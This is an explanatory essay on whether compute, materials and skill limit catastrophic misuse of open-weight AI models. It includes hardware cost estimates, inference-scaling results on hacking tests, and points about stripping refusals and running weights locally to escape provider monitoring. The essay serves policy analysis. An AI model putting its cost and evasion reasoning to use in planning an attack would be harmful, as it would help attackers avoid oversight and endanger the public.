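# The computing power, materials and access needed to cause a catastrophe with a cheap AI model

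## Why having a dangerous model may not be enough to cause a catastrophe

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, code or instructions in answer to a request. A developer first trains it by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the output is useful. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, and whoever uses the model pays for it each time. Usage is measured in tokens, which are pieces of text about three-quarters of an English word long, so a 600-word answer takes about 800 tokens. A token budget is the most tokens a model may use on one attempt at a task. A copy is one running session of a model working on its own task, and one server can run many copies at once.

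Most of the strongest models stay on servers that their developers control, but anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them on their own or rented hardware. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* explains that a developer can monitor, refuse or cut off the customers of a hosted model, but not people who run the weights themselves. Those people may also be able to train away the model's refusals.

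A cheap AI model might give real uplift to someone who wants to kill on a large scale. (Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI help than with other available means, such as the internet.) In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company that sells AI models, fears that "a genius in everyone's pocket" could in effect make everyone a PhD virologist. The resource filter is the opposing claim that most people who can obtain such a model would still lack other things they need for an attack. They may need computing power to run many copies, physical materials, laboratory skill or access to the target systems, and downloading the model provides none of these.

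### The chain from holding a model to causing harm

The claim is easiest to examine as a chain of multiplications. Start with the number of people who can obtain the model, N. Multiply by the share of them who want mass harm, then by the share of those people who can gather the other resources, then by the share of the people still left who succeed:

$$\text{successes} = N \times P(\text{motive}) \times P(\text{resources} \mid \text{motive}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{motive, resources})$$

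The vertical bar means "among people with", and ignoring it can make the answer wrong by a factor of thousands. In an invented example, ten million people hold a model, one in 100,000 of them wants mass harm, and one in 100 of all holders could gather what an attack needs. Multiplying these figures gives 100 would-be attackers, one of them equipped. But the 100 are not a random sample of the ten million, so the same population averages can fit very different results. If the would-be attackers are mostly isolated and disorganised, perhaps one in 10,000 of them could equip themselves, and the expected number of equipped attackers falls to 0.01. If most of them belong to a single wealthy sect, half might manage it, and the expected number rises to 50.

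Amodei thinks that the ability and the motive to cause a catastrophe may be negatively correlated. A person able to release a plague is probably a highly trained biologist with a stable career and a lot to lose, and such people seldom want to murder strangers. He grants exceptions, including the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years, and the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, the suspected sender of the American anthrax letters of 2001. He worries that AI would break this correlation by giving a disturbed loner the abilities of a virologist.

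Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, builds such a chain for an epidemic started on purpose by an individual or a group of up to five people. He divides the population into people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everybody else, and estimates the shares for each group. His figures seem to contradict Amodei. Among people who could engineer a virus, he puts the yearly rate of trying about ten times higher for the biologists than for those with a bachelor's degree. Both can probably be right, since Amodei is discussing the wish to kill many people and Righetti the choice of a virus as the means, and people tend to use the methods they know. In his scenario with strong AI help, Righetti also doubles the rate of trying for the two less trained groups. A better model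 may therefore raise the share who attempt an attack as well as the share who could carry one out, in which case an estimate that holds motive fixed while ability rises would be too low.

Success also depends on motive, because determined people try again. For software, another attempt may cost little more than the tokens it uses, so what matters to an attacker is the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $50 and one in twenty works, each success costs $1,000. In a laboratory, each retry can take weeks, and much of the difference between failure and success is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain from experience and in-person teaching, which is hard to pass on in writing. Righetti therefore treats perseverance as an input to laboratory success. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, failed several times to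 make biological agents such as anthrax before it gave up and made sarin, a nerve gas.

The obstacles also interact. The experts Righetti interviewed mostly described layers of defence, each with holes, rather than a single hard step that stops everyone. Removing one layer does little if the others are strong, but removing two can multiply the risk. A model that teaches laboratory technique may therefore look harmless where suppliers check every order, and much more dangerous where they don't.

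### Low-labour and high-labour attacks

The importance of computing power depends on how much work the model must do, which varies enormously. A home baker who asks a model why a loaf collapsed needs one answer of perhaps 800 tokens. A telephone company that uses a model to answer its customers around the clock might handle 20,000 conversations a day at 5,000 tokens each. That is 100 million tokens a day and 36.5 billion a year, about 46 million times what the baker used. (These figures are illustrative.) The baker needs one copy of the model for a few seconds, whereas the company needs many copies for as long as it has customers.

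Harmful uses divide in the same way, by how much work the model does. In a low-labour attack it does a small amount, such as giving advice or producing one piece of software. A high-labour attack, such as a sustained campaign against many institutions, needs many copies working for a long time. Limits on computing power would hardly prevent low-labour attacks. Amodei imagines a model that guides an unskilled person over weeks or months, much as technical support talks a customer through a repair. At 50,000 tokens a day for three months, this would take 4.5 million tokens, which the telephone company above would use in little more than an hour. If anything stops a person who has good advice, it will be a lack of materials or manual skill, or loss of nerve.

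There is better reason to expect that a lack of computing power would prevent many high-labour attacks. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that a developer who has just trained a leading model can use the same chips to run it, and cites an estimate by Amodei that they could run "millions" of copies. Somebody who downloads the weights gets none of the chips. Ord also considers what would happen if developers improved their models mainly by having them use more inference on each task. If each task took a hundred times as much inference, the same chips could handle only 1% as many tasks. Users of open-weight models would have to supply the extra computing power themselves, and Ord concludes that this would make such models both less useful to them and less dangerous.

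That conclusion holds for attackers who need a large volume of output. Someone who wants a single answer can absorb a hundredfold rise in tokens without much trouble, since 800 tokens become 80,000. And if the product spreads by itself, the size of the damage doesn't depend on how much work the model does, and that work may be over before the damage starts. A contagious disease is the obvious example, and self-copying software is a milder one.

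### What counts as a catastrophe

California's legislature put a number on the word in Senate Bill 53, which became law on 29 September 2025. The text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property damage or losses of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of the following:

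- helped someone, at the level of an expert, to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes risks from information that is already public in substantially similar form, so it effectively requires uplift. Lawmakers chose the act's numerical threshold, and a California Assembly committee analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill set it at more than 100 people.

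An event that kills millions is a much higher threshold than California's. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway and, by Amodei's count, killed 14 people and injured hundreds more. The attack passes California's numerical threshold if at least 37 of the injured were seriously hurt, but one million deaths would be about 70,000 times its death toll.

How many people could cause a catastrophe depends on how much harm counts as one. Under California's threshold, one success by a competent group may be enough, and an attack on computers can meet the billion-dollar test without hurting anyone. If the threshold is millions of deaths, either one successful attack must spread on its own or a very large number of attacks must succeed. Amodei regards biology as the worst danger by far and thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people. The filter can therefore be weak at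 the lower threshold and strong at the higher one, even for the same model in the same hands.

The Californian definition also fits cheap models poorly, because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require further legislation. The words "single incident" raise another difficulty. A high-labour campaign could take a little money from each of many thousands of victims and pass $1 billion in total, but arguably no one incident would meet the test.

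### Bostrom's world without a filter

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if everyone could get the other resources needed to cause a catastrophe. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white or grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main illustration is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

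Bostrom considers the possible responses, and each fails. Szilard cannot keep the discovery secret, because others will make it too and because he would have to reveal it to colleagues to warn them. A government could close the physics departments, but expelled students would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the discovery on their own. Confiscating the materials would also fail, because metal is everywhere and broken glass would lie around for decades. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed, people give up glass and electricity, and the authorities punish possession with measures such as execution on the spot.

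In terms of the chain, Bostrom sets the shares for resources and success close to one, so the result depends only on the number of people and their motives. He assumes a "wide and recognizably human distribution" of motives, which includes a small group, the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. That would be more than 8,000 people worldwide, or more than five among five million people who had downloaded a model.

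Some evidence suggests that few people have the motive to cause a catastrophe. A commenter on *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, an essay about AI and bioweapons, recalls that the security writer Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for terrorist plots that would do great damage with few resources. Readers supplied plenty, but terrorists have not been carrying them out. This is better evidence about motives than the rarity of biological attacks, which might only show that such attacks are difficult. Amodei considers a similar point the best objection to his own fears, since most disturbed people may be incapable of months of patient work, and a disease does not suit the fantasies of many violent people. He still calls this flimsy protection. The hijackers of September 2001 were patient, and a motive of this kind has to arise only once. The essay on open-weight models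 adds that a few well-publicised incidents might inspire imitators, as mass shootings have in the United States. The share of people with the motive is therefore probably very small, but it could grow.

How small it would have to be depends on how much damage each success does. Bostrom compares two tasks that both take five semi-skilled people a year. If the result is one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities and civilisation would probably survive. If it is a disease that kills billions from a single release, he expects devastation within a few years. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

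He also argues that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive. That range spans about four factors of ten, and halving the number of attackers covers less than a third of one. By the same arithmetic, a resource filter that excludes half of would-be attackers reduces the risk only slightly. It begins to matter when it excludes nine in ten or 999 in a thousand.

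If materials are everywhere and some people can't be deterred, Bostrom sees only one general remedy against individuals, policing good enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack. He sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the feeds, and officers look into whatever it flags. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He does not recommend building it. He says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, acknowledges the danger of despotism, and does not judge whether the system would be good on balance. The case for watching everyone assumes that the materials are everywhere. Where they are scarce, Bostrom calls restricting access to them "a great way" to reduce some threats. For biology, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA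 to order, so that nobody else would need to own the machines.

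## The hardware and money needed to run one model

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets a very large file but still needs hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes the parts of an AI system available, from access, which is whether a particular person can use them. It divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (mainly software and interfaces) and utility (what the system can do, and in which languages). By this standard, an open-weight model that needs a data-centre server may be harder for most people to use than a closed one with a free chat page.

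Hardware and money are the requirements most likely to limit who can run a model. They are also fairly easy to estimate, because two short formulas give the memory and computation a model needs.

### Memory and computation

A computer has to keep a model's parameters in fast memory while it runs the model. The space they take up is their number times the size of each one:

$$\text{memory in bytes} \approx \text{parameters} \times \frac{\text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

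Many developers train their models with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. At that size, Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, takes up 810 GB. Quantization shrinks a model by rounding its parameters so that each can be stored in fewer bits. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 405 GB at 8 bits per parameter and about 203 GB at 4 bits.

Besides the parameters, the memory has to hold a cache of intermediate results for all the text so far, so that the computer doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model usually takes about 20% more memory than its parameters alone. They put the cache at 123 GB for the longest text Llama can handle, which is 128,000 tokens. A copy that works through a long task therefore needs much more memory than one that answers a short question.

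The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. For every token, each parameter that takes part accounts for about one multiplication and one addition:

$$\text{FLOP per token} \approx 2 \times \text{active parameters}$$

(This leaves out the work of relating each new token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.)

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters among many sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. This takes much less computation than a dense model of the same total size. It takes just as much memory, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to stay loaded.

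### A trillion parameters in one server

Mistral AI, a French developer, released the weights of its model Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026. The model has 128 experts and uses four of them, plus one shared expert, for each token, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral AI's own page, *Mistral Large 4* (2026), gives 1.05 trillion parameters in total and 52 billion active ones. Some descriptions give 49 billion active parameters, because the higher figure includes the layers that turn text into numbers at the start and numbers into text at the end, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Either way, the model needs about 10^11 FLOP per token. Llama 3.1 405B has well under half as many parameters but needs about eight times as much computation per token, because it uses all of its parameters each time.

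This saving seems to have a large effect on Mistral's prices. Mistral Medium 3.5 is a dense model with 128 billion parameters, and Spheron, a company that rents out AI hardware, lists Mistral's price for it as $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. Large 4 has eight times as many parameters but costs $0.70 and $2.10 for the same amounts. A model's total size is evidently a poor guide to what it costs to use, although profit margins and competition also affect these prices.

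Somebody who wants to run Large 4 privately needs enough memory to hold it. The 4-bit file that Mistral published takes up about 610 GB, as the Polish technology site Spider's Web reports in *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, a common type in data centres, has 80 GB on each chip and 640 GB in all, so the file would leave only about 30 GB free. At exactly 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up 525 GB, but the published file works out at 4.6 bits. The extra is probably because 4-bit formats also store a scaling factor for each small group of parameters, and because developers tend to keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision.

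That would leave only 30 GB of the server's memory for the cache and other uses. Adding the usual 20% brings the requirement to about 730 GB, so an eight-H100 server could manage short conversations at best. One server is still enough if it has newer chips. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral asks for four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips. Eight H200 chips, with 141 GB each, would also hold the 4-bit file comfortably and could barely fit the 8-bit version, which is slightly more than 1 TB.

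Such a server is expensive to buy. In early 2025 Solaiman and colleagues priced an H100 at about $25,000 and an H200 at about $32,000, and warned that these prices fluctuate heavily. Eight H100s would cost about $200,000 and eight H200s about $256,000, before the rest of the server and the electricity. Renting is far easier to afford. On 2 November 2026 Spheron charged $9.56 an hour for four H100s. At that rate, eight would cost $19.12 an hour, or about $13,800 for a month of continuous use, and the rent would take more than fourteen months to reach the chips' 2025 purchase price. This is one vendor's advertised price, and the newer chips that suit Large 4 better may well cost more per hour.

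Heavier compression lets the model run outside a data centre. Volunteers have compressed Large 4 into files of about 300 GB, at roughly 2 bits per parameter, and Lautier mentions a 1-bit version of 233 GB. Spider's Web reports that staff at Hugging Face, the site where Mistral published the weights, ran the model on a single Apple computer with 512 GB of memory. They must have used a compressed version, since the official 4-bit file would not fit. The model produced about 15 tokens a second, so an 800-token answer would take just under a minute.

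At 10^11 FLOP per token, that speed requires only 1.5 trillion operations a second, much less than the computer's processor can do. The main limit on a single copy's speed is usually the time it takes to read the active parameters from memory for every token. A server can therefore run many copies at once, by reading a parameter once and using it for several of them.

According to Lautier, nobody has published a measurement of how much performance the 1-bit and 2-bit versions lose. There is better evidence on 4-bit compression from the previous model in the series. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4*, Mistral AI's page for the 4-bit weights, warns that performance drops on texts longer than about 64,000 tokens and recommends the 8-bit weights for those. Compression therefore probably harms long tasks more than short questions. The 4-bit version also runs on older chips such as the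 H100, where it saves memory but is no faster.

### Renting, owning or using a hosted service

A person can pay a company that hosts the model, rent a server and run the weights on it, or run a smaller model at home. The table compares the three for an individual in late 2026.

| Route | Cost | Skill needed | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service, Mistral Large 4 | $0.70 per million input tokens, $2.10 per million output tokens | Typing into a chat window, or a little programming | The account, the payment, and every request and answer |
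| Rented server, Mistral Large 4 | About $19 an hour for eight H100s, the bare minimum | Basic server administration | The account, the payment, the chips and the hours of use, but not normally the text |
| Own gaming card, a model of about 24 billion parameters | About $2,000 for the card, plus a computer and electricity | Installing and setting up a program | Nothing after the download |

The three months of guidance that Amodei imagines would take 4.5 million tokens, which would cost less than $10 on Mistral's hosted service even if every token were an output token. Using the rented server for an hour a day for 90 days would cost about $1,700, provided the customer could stop paying between sessions. The rented server keeps the text of the conversations from the provider but costs around 180 times as much, though still less than many people spend on a holiday. On the Apple computer, each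 day's 50,000 tokens would take 56 minutes.

The cost at this scale would stop hardly anyone, and I doubt that the skill required would stop many more. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3*, a guide for users of a free program that runs models on servers, gives one short command for starting the previous model. Renting the machine and fixing problems takes some skill, but a great many programmers and system administrators have it. A beginner could also learn most of it by asking a hosted chatbot harmless questions about servers. Solaiman and colleagues make the related point that a well-designed interface lets people without technical training use a model, and that some of those people will be malicious.

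The routes differ most in what the provider can see and therefore stop. By Mistral's own account, Large 4 refuses 96.6% of harmful requests on average across three public tests, the highest rate among the open-weight models it compared. That figure describes the model before anyone has tried to train the refusals away. An attacker who ran the weights would also leave out any other protections. Mistral warns, according to the Russian news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), that the protections on its hosted service do not automatically carry over to people who run the weights themselves, who have to supply their own.

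Renting a server leaves less of a trail, but the customer still needs an account with a cloud company, which could check who they are. Running a model at home requires no such account, and Solaiman and colleagues describe locally hosted models as harder or impossible to monitor. They add that the free credits cloud companies offer to researchers and new customers can also help malicious users. The hardware needed for a large model therefore does less to stop attackers than to push them towards a company that knows something about them. If a model small enough for a home computer is dangerous, attackers don't need to go through such a company.

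### What a gaming card can run

A typical gaming computer has 16 to 32 GB of ordinary memory and a graphics card with somewhat over 10 GB of its own, according to Spider's Web. That is far too little to run Mistral Large 4. A better card can run a smaller model, such as Mistral Small 3.2. Its 24 billion parameters take up 12 GB at exactly 4 bits each, but a 4-bit version needs a card with at least 24 GB, according to its Hugging Face page, *Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct-2506*. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB and had a list price of $1,999 at its launch in January 2025, can handle texts of about 131,000 tokens, while a 24 GB card is limited to shorter ones.

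The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail frontier models by a year or less, according to *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (December 2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch compared them on several measures, including two sets of exam-style questions (GPQA and MMLU) and LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. It concludes that any ability at the frontier will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

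The conclusion seems to me stronger than the measurements support. None of these tests measures whether a model can carry out a long task in an unfamiliar computer system, or help somebody whose laboratory work has gone wrong. Developers can also tune a small model to do well on well-known tests without making it as useful as its scores suggest, so the lag in practical work is probably longer than the lag in test scores. And if frontier models start to improve faster, a constant lag of one year means a growing gap in ability. But even a lag of two or three years would only postpone the problem, because an ability that needs a data-centre server today would later run on a card that the provider of the weights, the cloud companies and the police know nothing about.

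Such hardware can already support some harmful uses. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a January preprint by a researcher at RAND, an American research institute, examines models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri first collected test results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. The data seem older than the preprint's date suggests, because the newest of Meta's Llama models that it compares date from December 2024. The highest average in the collection was only 52%, so 35% was not a demanding score by the standards of frontier models. Puri also warns that a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model is useful, because many researchers suspect developers of fitting models to the tests.

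He then worked out how much computing power a criminal campaign would need. He took historical cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images, broke each into the texts, pictures and recordings that a model would have to produce, and measured the computation for each item on a V100, an old Nvidia chip. Since nobody knows exactly how long the messages or how sharp the pictures would have to be, he repeated the calculation over many plausible values. A single V100 or a desktop Apple chip could handle most of the range. Ten V100s, which he says cost "mere thousands of dollars on eBay", would provide more computing power than his upper estimate for every campaign he considered.

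This is good evidence that a shortage of computing power won't prevent such campaigns. It is weaker evidence about what small models can do, because the calculation assumes that a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters writes well enough for the job, which Puri concedes is not fully proven. Some of the experiments he cites support the assumption. In one, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and about as persuasive as many larger models. In others, people recognised faked faces and voices from very small models only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

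These harms are serious, but few would count as a catastrophe under either threshold considered earlier. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion lost to business email fraud in 2023, which is nearly three times California's threshold but adds up a great many separate frauds. He does not test whether a small model could break into a well-defended network or give reliable advice on a biological weapon. Those tasks require detailed knowledge or long chains of steps in which early mistakes spoil later ones. A small model has fewer parameters to store knowledge, and a gaming card has less memory for a long record of the work so far. These weaknesses make a dangerous small model less likely but don't rule one out, because its user could search the internet for missing facts and try again after failures.

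Puri also measured several ordinary uses of AI, including predicting the structure of proteins and transcribing customer service calls, and each needed more computing power than any of the criminal campaigns. He concludes that a government limit on computing power low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the protein research.

### Why the same ability gets cheaper while the newest models do not

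The hardware that runs a model is only part of what determines the price of using it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to measure how quickly a given level of ability gets cheaper. They collected token prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens that each model used on a test, which gives the price of taking the whole test. Counting whole tests matters because many newer models charge less per token but write many more tokens before they answer. They then fitted this equation:

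$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2\,t + \text{error}$$

Here *t* is time, and β₂ is the rate at which the price changes when the score stays the same. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. The main estimate includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, since a careful buyer would ignore the rest.

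The price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year. If this continued, a task that costs $1,000 now would cost $100 to $200 in a year and $10 to $40 in two. The rate varied a lot with the level of ability. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the price fell about 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, is the closest of the tests used to the work involved in a cyberattack, but the researchers had only 21 prices from 19 models for it, and their margin of error included no fall at all.

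Prices fall because chips improve, companies compete and better methods let a model reach the same result with less computation. Only the last of these helps someone who keeps using the same gaming card. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, where competition leaves less room for high margins, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Prices still fell by a factor of about three a year, which is a better guide to how quickly the same card becomes more useful.

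Over the same period, the cost of running the newest models on these tests stayed about level or rose, and for some models a single run of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars. Newer models are often larger, and they reason at greater length because using more tokens on a task can improve the result. As ability has become cheaper, buyers have bought more of it rather than spending less.

Which of these trends matters to an attacker depends on whether the task gets harder over time. The knowledge needed to grow a particular bacterium doesn't change, so a model that can supply it will keep getting cheaper. But defenders of computer networks can use new models to find and fix weaknesses, so an attacker who needs to find the ones they missed may have to keep paying for a model close to the best available.

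## How spending more computation on a task changes what a model can do

The cost of a hard task depends on both the price of each token and how many tokens the user chooses to use. The same model can fail at a problem when it has to answer at once and solve it after several hours of work. An estimate of what a downloaded model could do for an attacker is therefore of little use unless it specifies a computing budget.

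### Four ways to spend more

The simplest way to spend more computation on a task is to let the model reason for longer. It writes a draft, looks for mistakes and revises, and the user sees only the final answer. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord compares this to giving an employee 1,000 minutes rather than ten to write a report for a client.

Other tasks need a long series of actions. A model that repairs software runs a command, reads the result and decides what to try next, perhaps hundreds of times. The record of this work soon becomes too long for the model to read at once, so a program around the model replaces the older part with a summary. This step, called compaction, lets a single run continue almost indefinitely.

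The user can also pay for more attempts. They can run the model again after a failure, either from a clean start or with notes on what went wrong, or they can run several copies on the same problem in parallel and keep the best result. Ten attempts cost about the same either way, but parallel attempts finish sooner and need more hardware at once.

Token totals for long runs can be misleading, because the model rereads its history at every step. With a history of 100,000 tokens, 500 steps use 50 million tokens, even if the model writes only a few hundred thousand. Many providers charge much less for text the model has just read, so such a run can be surprisingly cheap.

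### Ord's argument in both directions

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ord (2025) argues that heavy inference would make open-weight models less dangerous, but also gives a reason it could have the opposite effect.

The first half, described earlier, is that heavy users would have to pay for the extra inference themselves, which Ord calls "bring your own compute" in the 80,000 Hours interview. Someone who steals the weights of a closed model would also have to pay for it.

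People who need only a few good answers can use a great deal of computation on each one, so a weaker model may be enough for them. Ord gives the example of somebody who wants information about chemical or biological weapons. He cites Epoch AI research suggesting that ten times as much inference improves results about as much as three to ten times as much training. In his illustration, a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference. The first model is far below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's law, and the second is well above it.

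The cost of a 10,000-fold increase in tokens depends on how many tokens the task used originally. An 800-token answer would become 8 million tokens, which would cost about $17 at Mistral's price for Large 4 output. For the telephone company imagined earlier, which uses 100 million tokens a day, the daily bill would rise from $210 to $2.1 million. On cost alone, therefore, the first half of the argument describes high-labour attacks and the second half describes low-labour ones.

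According to Ord, extra computation helps most on tasks where someone can check the solution objectively, as in mathematics and programming, and on tasks that would take a person a long time or a lot of methodical thought. He also warns that current techniques often reach a plateau, after which more computation doesn't improve the answer.

A model's training partly determines where that plateau lies. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord explains that models lose coherence as their reasoning gets longer, unless the developer puts a lot of work into training them to avoid this. This weakens both halves of his argument. An old open-weight model may gain little from a large inference budget, so an attacker can't turn every weak model into a strong one by spending more. But a developer that releases a new model's weights also gives users the benefit of the training that makes long runs worthwhile,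 so the weights keep some value even when inference is expensive.

### How success rises with the budget

Some of the most direct measurements are in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on tests it ran with Irregular, a security company. Each organisation ran frontier models on some of its private hacking tests, with much larger budgets than evaluators normally allow. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. They compared models released in November 2025 with older ones.

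The newer models made better use of the extra budget. AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used:

$$\text{success rate} \approx a + b\,\log_2(\text{tokens})$$

Each doubling of the budget therefore added about the same number of percentage points, *b*. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability. The average run at the 50-million limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's runs averaged less than $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

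In an illustrative example from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. This implies a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the number of tokens doubles. If that pace continued, a 50% success rate would take about 650 million tokens. At $10 for 50 million tokens, such a run would cost $130, which many attackers could afford. An 80% success rate would take about 31 billion tokens and cost more than $6,000. Later gains cost much more than early ones because each equal gain requires doubling the tokens, and the success rate could level off long before it reaches 80%.

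AISI says its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate the success rates precisely. It also cannot say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the software around them.

Open-weight models can also benefit from more computation. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on Cybench, a set of 39 puzzles from hacking competitions, with three attempts at each puzzle and a spending cap on each attempt. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, succeeded in 76% of attempts under a cap of $0.80 and 86% under $2.10. GPT-5.5, a closed model from OpenAI, reached 94% under the higher cap. DeepSeek made up much of the difference by using its tools more, about 145 times per attempt compared with 21 for GPT-5.5.

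DeepSeek cost about $0.48 per success, including the cost of failed attempts, compared with $0.39 for GPT-5.5. (The published costs per solve are three times higher, apparently because the calculation divides the cost of all three attempts by the number of puzzles solved in one.) Raising DeepSeek's spending cap from $0.80 to $2.10 produced about 12 more successes, but at roughly $1.50 each, more than four times the average cost under the lower cap.

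Stronger hosted models were sometimes less useful for this work because they refused to do it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 of its 117 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused in all of its attempts, while DeepSeek never refused. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol's success rate was 87%, although other things may also have changed between the two tests.

Kassianik and colleagues also gave the models 31 questions about recorded break-ins to test defensive work. Doubling DeepSeek's spending cap to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, probably because a model that misses the crucial record early gains little from further searches. This is weak evidence that extra computation helps attackers more than defenders, because the questions are old and public, and some models answered about half of them without looking at the records.

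### Where the curves flatten

Hacking puzzles may be unusually good at rewarding long effort. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked at other fields as well. They took six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, and ran each one ten times per task on five tests:

- FrontierMath, which consists of very hard mathematics problems;
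- Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many academic fields;
- HealthBench, in which a grader compares medical answers with criteria written by doctors;
- SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering;
- TerminalBench, a set of practical tasks that the model carries out by typing commands.

The study also includes existing AISI results from two cyber tests: a set of 71 puzzles and a simulated company network. The table shows how much the average score on the other five tests rose when models could use more computation than evaluators usually allow.

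| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tried | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |

The gains in the last two rows are small partly because the budgets were already large. By contrast, HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but multiplying it by more than 600 made almost no difference. The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

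McFadyen and colleagues counted a model's score as flat if it rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models had flattened on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. On the 71 cyber puzzles, all ten models with results were still improving at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the newer ones kept improving. Newer models did better mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Needing fewer tokens was a less consistent reason for their improvement.

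These results probably understate what the models can do, because the researchers used one simple program to run every model. A program designed for a particular kind of task might get more out of the same budget.

### Cost per success and repeated attempts

A longer run can succeed more often and still cost more per success. Irregular proposed cost per success as a way to judge whether a cyber task is economically feasible. If every run uses its whole token budget and cost is proportional to tokens, a 50-million-token run costs $10 and a 2-million-token run costs $0.40. At AISI's illustrative rates, the short runs succeed 5% of the time, so each success costs $0.40 / 0.05 = $8. The long runs succeed six times as often, at 30%, but cost 25 times as much, so each success costs $10 / 0.30, or about $33.

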